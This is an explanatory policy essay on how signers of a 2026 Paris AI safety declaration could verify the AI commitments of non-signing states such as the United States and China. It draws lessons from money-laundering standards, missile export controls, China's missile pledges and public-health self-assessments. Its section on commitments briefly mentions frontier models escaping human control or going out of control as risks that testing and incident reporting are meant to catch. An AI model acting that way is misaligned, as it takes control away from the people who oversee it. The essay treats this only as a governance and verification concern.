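# Verifying the AI safety commitments of states outside an international agreement

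## What does it mean to check a state that has not joined?

International agreements on dangerous technologies usually start without some of the states the danger concerns, either because those states dislike the rules or because nobody asked them to join. What those states do can undo the agreement, so its members have reason to find out what is happening there and to press for improvements. Financial regulators, aviation authorities, the parties to the ozone treaties and arms control bodies have all faced this problem, and governments now face it with artificial intelligence (AI).

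On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list of signatures in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes neither the United States nor China, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin call the two leading AI powers in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). The US Treasury secretary did take part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

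Six days later, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and coercion. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both texts. China objected to the American one as an exclusive grouping, but it was also talking with Washington about how the two countries could warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). An outsider is therefore a state that has not accepted one particular set of commitments, though it may have accepted others. A state's position can also change. China was among the 62 states that signed the closing statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States refused. By November 2026, the United Kingdom had become an insider and China an outsider.

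The nine governments have two reasons to care about states that have not joined. Harm from an AI system can cross borders, so Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect national regulation to be inadequate even inside the state that adopts it. They also point to competition. Opponents of AI regulation already argue that it makes a country lose its lead, and that argument is stronger if a rival accepts no rules.

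### The third-state rule

The signers in Paris cannot hold the United States or China to their text, and a full treaty would not give them that power either. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the United Nations treaty that governs how states make treaties, an agreement creates neither duties nor rights for a state that is not a party (a "third State") unless that state consents. According to a scholarly commentary on the Convention, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, the rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states, though it is not absolute.

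A treaty can place an obligation on a third State under Article 35, but only if the parties intended the provision to do so and the third State expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because under Article 36 a third State is presumed to assent to a right the parties meant it to have unless there is some sign to the contrary. A state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to bind third States as customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as law.

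This difference between duties and benefits affects how a group can reach outsiders. The members of an AI treaty could not order a non-member to admit inspectors, but they could offer it early warning of serious incidents if it agreed to report its own. A state that declined would not receive the warnings and would have no obligation to report.

Members can also act without the other state's consent. They can try to persuade it. They can attach conditions to their trade with it, since Article 34 limits a treaty's effect on outsiders but does not stop members from governing their own exports and markets, though trade agreements may. And they can observe it from outside by reading what it publishes, testing the models its companies release, or tracking the chips their own companies sell there.

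The Paris text probably does not bind even the states that signed it. The Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states under international law. Companies signed the Paris text alongside governments, and it has no clause on ratification or entry into force, so it is best read as a political promise. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

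Where there is a real treaty, a state can stand at several distances from it.

| Position | What the state has done | What it owes under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Accepted the treaty, which is in force for it | Performance in good faith |
| Signatory | Signed, but not yet ratified where the treaty requires ratification | No acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join |
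| Adherent | Declared that it will follow the standard without joining | Nothing, unless the declaration meets the test of Article 35 |
| Any other outsider | Neither signed nor declared anything | Nothing, apart from customary law |

"Adherent" is not a term of the Convention, under which a signatory that has not ratified is still a third State. A news report that a country has "signed" something does little to show whether the country is bound, because some treaties bind on signature, others bind only on ratification, and declarations like the one in Paris may not bind at all.

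Checking a state also means different things depending on its relation to the agreement. With a party, the checker compares conduct with a promise, and the treaty may give a right of access. An adherent has also made a promise, but nobody has a right of access unless it agrees to inspection. A state that has promised nothing can answer any criticism by saying that the standard is not its own. A finding that its companies test their models poorly may be accurate without showing a breach. Such a finding is useful because it helps the members decide what to sell to that state, what to buy from it, and how far to restrain themselves.

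### Setting, verifying, assisting, enforcing

Discussions of compliance often fail to distinguish four activities that differ in who can perform them and whose consent they need. Setting a standard means deciding what counts as safe conduct. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state or company meets that standard. Technical assistance means providing money, training, staff or tools to a state that wants to meet the standard but cannot yet. Enforcement means penalizing a state that does not comply.

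Ho and colleagues make similar distinctions in their list of what international AI bodies might do. They treat setting safety norms, supporting their implementation and monitoring compliance as separate functions, and they include audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under monitoring. They add another function, control of inputs, which means managing models, data and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). When they surveyed the field in 2023, they found early work on standards and American, Japanese and Dutch controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but little implementation support, oversight or certification. Governments could therefore write standards and withhold chips before anyone had a working way to establish whether a given state deserved help or pressure.

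A group of states can write a standard or restrict its own exports without consulting anyone outside it, but it can assist only a willing recipient. Verification requires the outside state's cooperation if it relies on a self-assessment report or a visit by foreign experts, but not if it relies on satellite photographs. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, though they allow that rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The threat of sanctions can also interfere with verification and assistance, because a government that expects to be sanctioned for admitting a weakness has good reason not to admit it, even if it would have welcomed help.

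States outside an agreement can also check its members. The Paris signers, for example, agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a public repository, which non-signers can read.

### What the commitments ask for, and of whom

The commitments concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bruun and colleagues define it by comparison with today's most advanced models, so a model that qualifies this year will later stop qualifying. A state can therefore gain or lose a frontier developer with no change in its laws.

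Companies normally make the promise to test before release, because they have the models. A company's staff, or evaluators it lets in, look for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and for signs that the system might escape human control. To back the promise, the company has to show its results and give an independent party enough access to repeat part of the work. The developers who signed in Paris undertook to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. A state that commits itself to testing must instead show that its law requires the tests, that a competent authority reads the results, and that no developer on its territory escapes the requirement.

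Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer and can try to remove its safeguards. Here too the company makes the main promise, and it would have to show its access controls and the results of security audits. It cannot show everything, since a full description of the defences would help a thief. A state might promise to protect its companies against foreign intelligence services, and it could partly demonstrate this. It might also promise not to steal other countries' models, but it could hardly demonstrate that at all. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights deliberately, so a verifier would check what they tested before publication rather than whether they kept the weights secret. The Paris signers acknowledged the risk that users remove safeguards from such models but made no specific commitment on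 how to prevent it.

In incident reporting, a company tells its government about an event such as a model taking part in a serious cyberattack or going out of control, and the government tells other governments. A state that reports no incidents may have had none, may have failed to notice them, or may be withholding them, so a checker needs some independent source to tell which is true. Reporting also requires a channel between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but in mid-November VOA still described it as not operational, with communication relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

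A limit on training is the hardest commitment for a state to show it has kept. The limit might be a pause, a licence, or a ceiling on the compute that goes into one model, measured as a total number of operations (FLOP). A company can make such a promise for itself and open its records. The Paris developers promised mechanisms to shut down a model within their control, including during training, but did not promise a ceiling on compute. A state that promises a limit answers for everyone in its territory, perhaps including its own military, and has to show that no training anywhere broke the limit. Ho and colleagues suggest that control over inputs such as chips could make this monitoring more feasible.

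A company can make commitments even if its government has not joined. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, signed in Paris when the United States did not. Evaluators from a member state may therefore learn a good deal about two of the most important developers in a state outside the agreement. They learn nothing this way about Google, Meta or xAI, which are not among the signatories, or about any Chinese developer. A company's signature also gives no assurance about what its home government will later permit or demand.

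### Three kinds of outsider

Among states outside an agreement, those with frontier developers matter most to its success. The most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear there first, and their companies set the pace that members' companies feel they must match. The United States and China are both such states, but they object to different things. Bruun and colleagues record that the United States stayed away from the launch of a United Nations dialogue on AI governance in September 2025 and argued in the Security Council that centralized control would stifle innovation and empower authoritarian uses of AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a largely Chinese group of contributors, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". An agreement designed to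 meet the Chinese objection could easily strengthen the American one.

Other outsiders host large data centres but have no frontier developer of their own. A foreign company may use those data centres to train a model that its home state or chip supplier would not allow. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The buildings, electricity bills and customer records are in the host state, so a group trying to find out who trained which model may need that state's help more than that of the developer's government.

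Other states have neither. Their people use frontier models and can suffer from their failures, and an attacker can use an AI tool from anywhere. These states may also not stay in this position. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years, within reach of many more governments and companies. The resulting model would be behind the frontier by then, but it could still do harm.

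Most states are outside the main AI agreements. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counted which countries had endorsed or joined seven prominent initiatives: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Of the 193 UN member states, 118 took part in none of them, and another 44 took part in only one or two. The seven countries that took part in all seven are the members of the G7, partly because the list includes a G7 statement.

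All 29 states in the UN's group of Western European and other states took part in at least one of the seven initiatives, while 48 of 54 African states and 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific took part in none. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which would have made participation look far broader. It also counted endorsements, which do not show how states behave, and several of the initiatives came from groups that most states could not have joined.

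Attendance has since widened. The UN dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share practices, so attending does not mean a state has accepted any standard that others could check it against.

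## How do standards written by a few states come to bind others?

Small groups of states have written rules that most of the world now follows, even though no treaty obliges outsiders to accept them. In finance, 38 jurisdictions and two regional organizations set the standard on money laundering for more than 200 jurisdictions. In arms control, seven governments secretly negotiated a list of missile technology that now helps define what UN members may not send to North Korea. Both the standard and the list came to apply to outsiders through bodies the outsiders had already joined and through national law.

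### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7, a group of seven large industrialized states, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at its Paris summit in 1989 to combat money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income). The FATF began with 16 members and issued forty Recommendations in 1990. In 2001 its mandate expanded to include combating the financing of terrorism. The Recommendations are not a treaty and have no legal force of their own.

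Under the standards, a state should make money laundering a crime and give its authorities the power to confiscate the proceeds. It should require banks to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. It should also set up a financial intelligence unit to receive those reports and pass them on to investigators.

Nine regional bodies extend the Recommendations to states outside the FATF. They include MONEYVAL, a Council of Europe committee that covers much of Europe, and the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF). CFATF's *Global Network* explains that the regional bodies help their members apply the standard and also evaluate how well they do so. A government that joins one therefore accepts the FATF's rules through a group of its neighbours, without belonging to the group that wrote them. The FATF has 38 member jurisdictions and two member regional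 organizations, according to *The FATF*, a 2026 page by Japan's Ministry of Finance. That count includes Russia, whose membership the FATF has suspended. FATF (2026) puts the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions, so more than 160 of them are not FATF members.

Larger institutions then endorsed the FATF standards. In Resolution 1617 of 2005, the UN Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement them. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, but urging is not a decision, so the resolution added more to the standards' authority than to their legal force. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also adopted the standards as their benchmark for assessing a country's defences against money laundering.

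The last step is national law, the only step that binds a bank. In 2018, for example, the FATF extended its Recommendation 15 to businesses that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and urged countries to license or register them. A cryptocurrency exchange in a non-member state had no legal duty under that change until its own legislature or regulator acted. It then had an ordinary legal duty that local authorities could enforce. The non-member state's government consents at each of these steps, though not always freely, since the FATF publishes lists of deficient jurisdictions that can drive foreign banks away.

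### Following export controls without joining

Export control groups have no comparable regional network and instead invite outsiders to become adherents. The G7 states founded one such group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in 1987. Its members, called partners, apply common Guidelines to an Annex of listed goods. The strictest rules cover complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018), the drafters chose these numbers because a relatively crude nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and because 300 kilometres was the strategic distance in the most compact regions where they thought such weapons were likely to be used.

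For its first 27 years the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had no set form for adherence, so a government could write to Washington or have a spokesman announce it at a briefing. Since 2014 a state has had to notify the regime's contact point in writing that it will control every item on the Annex according to the Guidelines and will accept later changes to both. A state doesn't need anyone's approval to become an adherent, whereas all 35 partners must agree before a new partner joins.

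Few states have used the formal adherence procedure. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, last updated in April 2026, names Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) suggests that governments see adherence as second-class membership, and found that officials in many outside states did not know what it offered. Adherents can receive briefings on changes to the Annex and may propose changes themselves, but how often they get the chance depends on who chairs the regime. The regime's influence also extends beyond formal adherents, because a growing number of states follow the Guidelines or copy the European Union's version of the list without declaring adherence.

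The Security Council backed the MTCR more strongly than it backed the FATF. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to maintain effective controls on exports related to weapons of mass destruction. It does not require states to use the MTCR list, but Spector reports that some, including Cyprus and Iraq, adopted the list to comply. The Council also used the list to define the missile goods banned under its embargo on North Korea. MTCR partners may approve exports of listed items to most destinations at their own discretion, but no UN member, partner or not, has that discretion for North Korea.

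### China's missile pledges

Between 1992 and 2000, China made four promises to limit its missile exports, three of them in exchange for relief from American sanctions. The first grew out of a dispute over the M-11, a short-range missile. In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 equipment to Pakistan. That November, Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended to observe the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters". He added that the United States understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9.

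Chinese officials were less definite. A spokesman said that China "may consider observing" the guidelines, and after the Americans asked for clarification, the foreign ministry said that China "intends to abide" by them. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen reportedly made a firmer commitment in a letter of 1 February 1992. The letter was still unpublished in 1996, when the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reconstructed these exchanges. Later Chinese statements did not name either missile. Washington waived the sanctions in March 1992.

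In December, American newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had seen perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. China replied that the MTCR did not cover the M-11. The claim was hard to settle because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so its range depends on the assumed load. One press report had put the M-11's range at about 290 kilometres, just under the MTCR's threshold. Some American officials argued that China might not have broken the guidelines if it had modified the missiles. The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993 for shipments of M-11 equipment, but made no finding that China had sent whole missiles.

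China's next promise dealt with the problem of range. In a joint statement published in October 1994, it undertook not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An engineer with enough data on a missile's design can work out this capability, whatever range the seller advertises. But the promise covered only complete missiles. In October 1996 China declared that its commitments did not extend to the items on the Annex, such as components and production equipment. It also had not accepted the revised Guidelines of 1993, which extended the regime from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. A Chinese company could therefore violate the MTCR standard by shipping guidance units to Pakistan, and China could still say it had kept its promise.

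A joint statement of June 1998 covered components, but only for missile programmes in India and Pakistan. In November 2000 China went further, saying it would not help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish a list of goods needing an export licence "at an early date". In return, the United States waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed work on licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). China published the list 21 months later, in August 2002, and it closely matched the MTCR's.

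Once China had published its list, anyone could check whether Chinese law controlled an item. The dispute shifted from what China had promised to whether it enforced its own rules. In *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), the U.S. State Department complained that China had no system for checking where approved exports ended up and had not done enough to prosecute violators. It concluded that transfers by Chinese entities in 2002 and 2003 were contrary to the pledge of 2000. But a government may keep a promise not to assist a missile programme while failing to control its companies. Spector notes that American officials hesitate to accuse Beijing of a deliberate policy, and say instead that it cannot effectively police so large a volume of trade.

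The State Department describes a cycle in which American intelligence detected a transfer, China denied it or said that it broke no commitment, and long talks ended in a new pledge and a new waiver. This account comes from one party and rests largely on intelligence that other states cannot inspect. American sources also disagree about whether M-11 missiles reached Pakistan. The State Department says that Chinese entities delivered them after the 1992 pledge, the Congressional Research Service wrote in 1996 that nobody had confirmed their presence there, and Spector lists a Chinese decision not to transfer them among the MTCR's successes. Better drafting made a breach easier to define but could not establish what had arrived in Pakistan.

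China then applied to join the MTCR in 2004, the year it was admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets rules for nuclear exports. In *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, Zaborsky argued for admission, saying that membership would encourage further reform and that joint space projects would give China something to lose. He also described the opposing worry that China would read the rules as narrowly as possible and obstruct a body that decides by consensus. The MTCR partners failed to agree on China's application in October 2004. A US official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* said of the Chinese, "They're not there yet." The partners did not take up the application in 2005, and NTI still described it as under review in April 2026.

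### India's nuclear waiver

India got much more in return for alignment. Other states had founded the NSG in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. From 1992 the group's rules barred most nuclear trade with India, because India had nuclear weapons and would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In July 2005 the United States agreed to seek an exception for India. In return, India agreed to align its export controls with those of the NSG and the MTCR, among other steps.

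The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) granted India the exception on 6 September 2008. Its *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the Indian steps that formed the basis for the exception, some far easier to check than others. The IAEA's board had approved an inspection agreement for Indian civilian facilities, and its inspectors could visit the sites that India placed under it. A reader could compare India's export lists with the group's line by line. India also said that it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, which are hard to hide. But the text describes India's export control system as "capable of effectively controlling" nuclear transfers without giving a criterion for judging that.

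The waiver is vaguest about what happens if India breaks its commitments. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted trade to end if India tested another weapon, while India demanded an exemption without such conditions. Under the final text, the waiver is "based on" India's commitments, and members will meet if one of them thinks circumstances call for consultations. New Zealand declared that it expected a test to make the exemption void. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the group decides by consensus, so a single member could block a decision to cut off trade. The NSG could therefore be unable to respond as a group even if it were certain that India had tested a weapon.

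India later moved from alignment to membership in only one of the two groups, the MTCR. It applied in 2015 and joined in 2016, the first new partner since 2004. Its bid for the NSG ended in a stand-off in June 2016. Sood, in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, points to a shift in China's position since 2008. China was by then a member of the NSG but not of the MTCR.

A good record of following the rules was clearly not enough for admission to the MTCR. Brockmann and colleagues report that Türkiye blocked Cyprus's application for many years, and that Russia had refused all applicants from the European Union and NATO since 2004. The United States had made some earlier applicants give up their larger missiles in exchange for its support, but did not require this of India. Adherence may bring a state trade or relief from sanctions, as it did for India and China, but it does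 not guarantee membership.

### What makes a standard checkable

Duties must be specific enough that two people checking compliance with the same evidence would reach the same answer. The Missile Technology Control Regime's weight and range limits come close to this for complete missiles, as does the Financial Action Task Force's requirement that countries have a financial intelligence unit. China's first public statements in 1991 were too vague because they didn't specify which missiles and goods they covered.

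Specific duties are of limited use without an agreed way to judge whether states meet them. The FATF has published its assessment method since 2004, so a government can see in advance how evaluators will examine it and can contest a verdict on known grounds. Evaluators now judge technical compliance (whether the right laws and powers exist) separately from effectiveness (whether they produce results). China's position after 2002 shows why both are necessary. Its published list would have helped it on technical compliance, but most of the American complaints were about effectiveness.

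The MTCR has detailed lists but no such method. The State Department notes that the regime has no provision for reviewing a partner's licensing decisions and no built-in penalty for a wrong one. Partners exchange information and raise doubts bilaterally. No recognised body could therefore confirm an adherent's compliance or establish a breach.

Standards also change, and a state pledging to follow one has to specify whether its pledge covers later revisions. The FATF rewrote its Recommendations in 1996, 2003 and 2012. China pledged itself to the original MTCR Guidelines of 1987, so after the 1993 revision China and the MTCR partners were working from different texts. The MTCR's 2014 procedure prevents this by requiring adherents to accept all future changes, but that means committing to rules they have not seen and cannot vote on. The NSG tried a milder arrangement with India, asking its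 chair to consult India about proposed amendments so that India could keep up with them. A standard for frontier AI would need an arrangement for handling revisions early, because the models it covers will soon be out of date.

### The objection from lack of voice

Many outsiders have objected that they had no part in writing the rules. In a 1997 position paper, Pakistan called the MTCR a cartel of industrialized countries that served only their own security. Other critics feared that it would keep developing countries from building space launchers, which use much of the same technology as missiles. China complained that nobody had invited it to help write the Guidelines, and in 2000 an embassy spokesman cited their origin as one reason not to rush into joining. The MTCR is especially open to this criticism because no treaty prohibits missiles in general, whereas the NSG can point to a widely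 accepted treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Brockmann and colleagues think that Resolution 1540 eased some of this hostility in the 2000s by making export controls a duty of every state. China later revived the objection by sponsoring a General Assembly resolution on the harm that such controls do to peaceful uses of technology. The Security Council's endorsement was unlikely to remove the objection for good, because the Council has 15 members and most of the states that Resolution 1540 binds had no vote on it either.

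A government that had no say in writing a rule may also comply with it less fully, since it has less reason to interpret it generously. China's conduct is consistent with this but does not prove it. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it took a literal view of its obligations. It insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan that the group's rules would not have allowed, arguing that it had announced them three weeks before becoming a member.

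The FATF gives the states that follow its standards more of a say than the MTCR does. Its membership has grown to include China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. States that belong only to a regional body can attend FATF meetings in that body's delegation and speak on policy. In one recent year, 146 jurisdictions took part in person in its three plenary meetings, according to a summary of FATF figures in Nyman Gibson Miralis' *About the FATF*. The MTCR keeps its deliberations confidential even from states that have promised to follow whatever it decides.

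Jurisdictions that are not FATF members can speak at its meetings as part of a shared delegation, but they have no seat of their own and no part in decisions. The FATF has responded with a Guest Initiative for regions that have few members. The journalist Paul O'Donoghue reports that Barbados, Namibia and Thailand are to take part as individual countries for one year, starting with the October 2026 plenary. They are three of the more than 160 jurisdictions in the network that are not themselves members.

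## How far can a state's own compliance report be trusted?

A state that would never admit foreign inspectors may still agree to assess itself, so a self-assessment report is often the first evidence, and sometimes the only evidence, that members of an agreement can get from a state outside it. The state has an obvious motive to rate itself too highly. The best data on how much states do so come from public health, where governments at first scored themselves about 20 points out of 100 higher than visiting experts did, and in later years about 6 points higher.

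### Reports on Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council runs a self-reporting system that covers even states that have joined no arms control treaty. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups, including through export controls. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" for this purpose (quoted in WorldECR, *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). These duties are binding, but the Council only called on states to report on them, and asked for a first report within six months.

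A government lists its relevant laws and controls in its national report. Experts who work for the Council's 1540 Committee transfer the information to a matrix, a standard table of the resolution's obligations, and add what they find in other official sources. One part of the matrix, for example, covers whether a state punishes people who make biological weapons. If the government cites an article of its penal code, the experts enter it, and anyone can look it up. The state can then comment on the matrix and send corrections.

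An empty cell means the experts know of no such measure, though one may exist. A filled cell shows that a law exists, but it is weak evidence that customs officers or prosecutors apply it. The committee therefore treats the matrix as a reference tool, not a verdict on compliance.

The committee asks governments for missing information and puts those that want help in touch with donors, but it cannot make a government answer. In March 2023, almost nineteen years after the resolution, the committee's chair told the Council that no state had submitted a first report during the period under review, according to a statement on the United Nations website. Repeated requests were evidently not enough to get the remaining states to report.

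The Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and ordered a comprehensive review, to be conducted before December 2027, of how states carry out the resolution, according to a United Nations (2022) account of the vote. Such reviews need careful reading, because more entries in the matrices than at the last review could mean that states passed new laws, that they reported old ones for the first time, or that the experts searched more thoroughly.

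### Biological weapons reports without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It had 189 parties in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The convention has no inspectors. Instead, its parties exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, national biodefence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks.

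Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, describe the annual reports filed under the Biological Weapons Convention as a promising tool that has had limited effect. Few parties submit them, their completeness and accuracy are in doubt, and hardly anyone analyses them. Outsiders often cannot analyse them, because the United Nations publishes a report only if the state consents (UNODA, *CBM statistics*, 2024). A party can therefore file a report every year without any independent reader comparing it with other evidence.

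These reports are also harder to check than reports under Resolution 1540, because laws are normally public and the work inside a biodefence laboratory is not. Even an accurate list of equipment and organisms may leave the laboratory's purpose unclear, since developing a vaccine requires many of the same things as developing a weapon. A state's report on frontier AI would describe both laws and work that outsiders can't see. Anyone could read a law requiring tests before a model's release, but perhaps only the developer and its regulator would know whether a particular test took place.

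The parties have at least reopened the question of verification. They assigned a working group to develop measures to strengthen the Convention, possibly including legally binding ones, and UNIDIR (2026) lists compliance and verification among the group's topics. Confidence-building and transparency are a separate topic, which the group was due to discuss in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

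### Self-scores against expert scores in public health

To measure how accurate self-reports are, researchers need a second assessment of the same thing. The International Health Regulations provide one. These rules legally bind 196 states to maintain the capacity to detect, report and contain disease outbreaks, and to report regularly to the World Health Organization (WHO) on their progress.

From 2010 to 2017, governments assessed themselves using a long questionnaire. Many did not report, and only 60 countries did so in 2014, according to *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020). After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began that year, several review panels concluded that the self-assessments had not necessarily reflected accurately what countries could do.

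The WHO responded in 2016 with the Joint External Evaluation. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A state requests an evaluation and first assesses itself. A team of outside experts then spends a week in the country, compares the self-assessment with other evidence and identifies weaknesses with national officials. The evaluation produces scores from 1 to 5 and a list of recommended improvements. States still file their annual self-reports, so researchers can compare the two sets of scores.

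The first comparison, Tsai and Katz's *Measuring Global Health Security*, covered 32 countries that had both assessments in the same year. The experts' scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower than the countries' own. On a five-point scale, that gap can be the difference between a working system and one a country has only begun to build.

Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019) compared countries' scores for themselves with experts' scores, before and after the WHO replaced the self-assessment questionnaire, in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*. In 2017, under the old questionnaire, countries gave themselves an average of 75 out of 100, while the experts gave them 56. In 2018, under the new one, the averages were 53.2 and 52.6. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.59 to 0.87 (1 is a perfect linear relation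 and 0 is none). Kandel and colleagues do not state how many countries they compared, which makes these figures hard to weigh.

A larger sample did not show the near-perfect agreement of 2018. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) matched 108 pairs of assessments that 93 states completed between 2016 and 2023, with both assessments in a pair completed in the same calendar year. Self-scores were on average 13 points higher than the paired evaluation scores. The gap was 20 points in 2016–2017, 8 points in 2018–2020 and 6 points in 2022–2023. In the latest period, the average difference was not statistically significant for 25 of the 28 items, but with only 22 evaluations, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

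### What a high correlation can hide

In *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores and health coverage*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.92 between the overall self-scores and expert scores of 96 countries. Experts tended to give higher scores to countries that scored themselves higher, but a correlation does not detect exaggeration that all countries share. If every government added 20 points to its score, the correlation would not change.

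In the same data, a small average error did not mean that individual countries' scores were accurate. On the response to health threats at ports and airports, countries gave themselves 51.8 points on average, while the experts' average, converted to the same scale, was 43.8. The correlation was 0.77, so governments were too generous, but their scores put the countries in roughly the right order. On staffing, the averages were almost identical, at 55.9 and 56.0, but the correlation was only 0.51. Some countries must have rated themselves well above the experts' score and others well below it. These errors cancel out in the average, but that would be little help to a group deciding how to treat one particular state.

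The 0.92 could also result from governments copying the experts' scores rather than reporting honestly. Lee and colleagues used self-scores from 2019 and expert scores from 2016 to 2019, so many governments had already seen the experts' verdict when they scored themselves. Bishowkarma and colleagues reduce this problem by using assessments from the same year, but a government may still have filed its report after the experts left. The experts also start from the government's own assessment, so the two scores are never fully independent.

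Not everyone agrees that the two systems now match. In *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment*, Stone, Weg and colleagues (2022) compared scores from 2018 and 2019 to see whether the US Department of Defense could use them to plan its health work abroad. They tried three ways of converting one scale to the other and concluded that the scores did not align, partly because the two systems define many capacities differently. Kandel and Bishowkarma work for the WHO, which designed both systems, so disagreement from outside the WHO deserves some weight. The 8-point gap that Bishowkarma and colleagues found for 2018–2020 falls between the two positions.

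### Why the gap narrowed

The new form probably helped. The old questionnaire had 256 questions. Its 2018 replacement had 24 indicators, and for each one a government chose which of five levels, each with its own description, fitted it best. Kandel and colleagues credit the more specific wording, among other things. To take an invented example, a government that has to choose between "a plan exists" and "staff have tested the plan in an exercise" has less room to rate itself generously.

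The prospect of a visit may also have affected the scores. Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell on every item between 2016 and 2017, before the WHO changed the form. The average for legislation dropped from about 81 to 73. They suggest that governments had learned the experts' standard, or had become more careful because experts might visit. They also mention a lack of money, which could have weakened the capacities themselves. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

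The remedy for an inaccurate report depends on whether the government lied or used a looser standard. Tsai and Turbat expected countries with strong civil liberties to have smaller gaps between their own reports and outside evaluations, since journalists and citizens could expose a false claim. In the raw figures for the 74 countries with published evaluations, those countries had larger gaps. After adjusting for development, civil liberties had no clear effect, while more developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap. Tsai and Turbat think these countries mostly interpret the criteria differently. Bishowkarma and colleagues offer a compatible explanation: officials may count a capacity as soon as it exists, while outside experts want to see it work. If so, a clearer reporting form can remove much of the error, but it would do less about a government determined to deceive.

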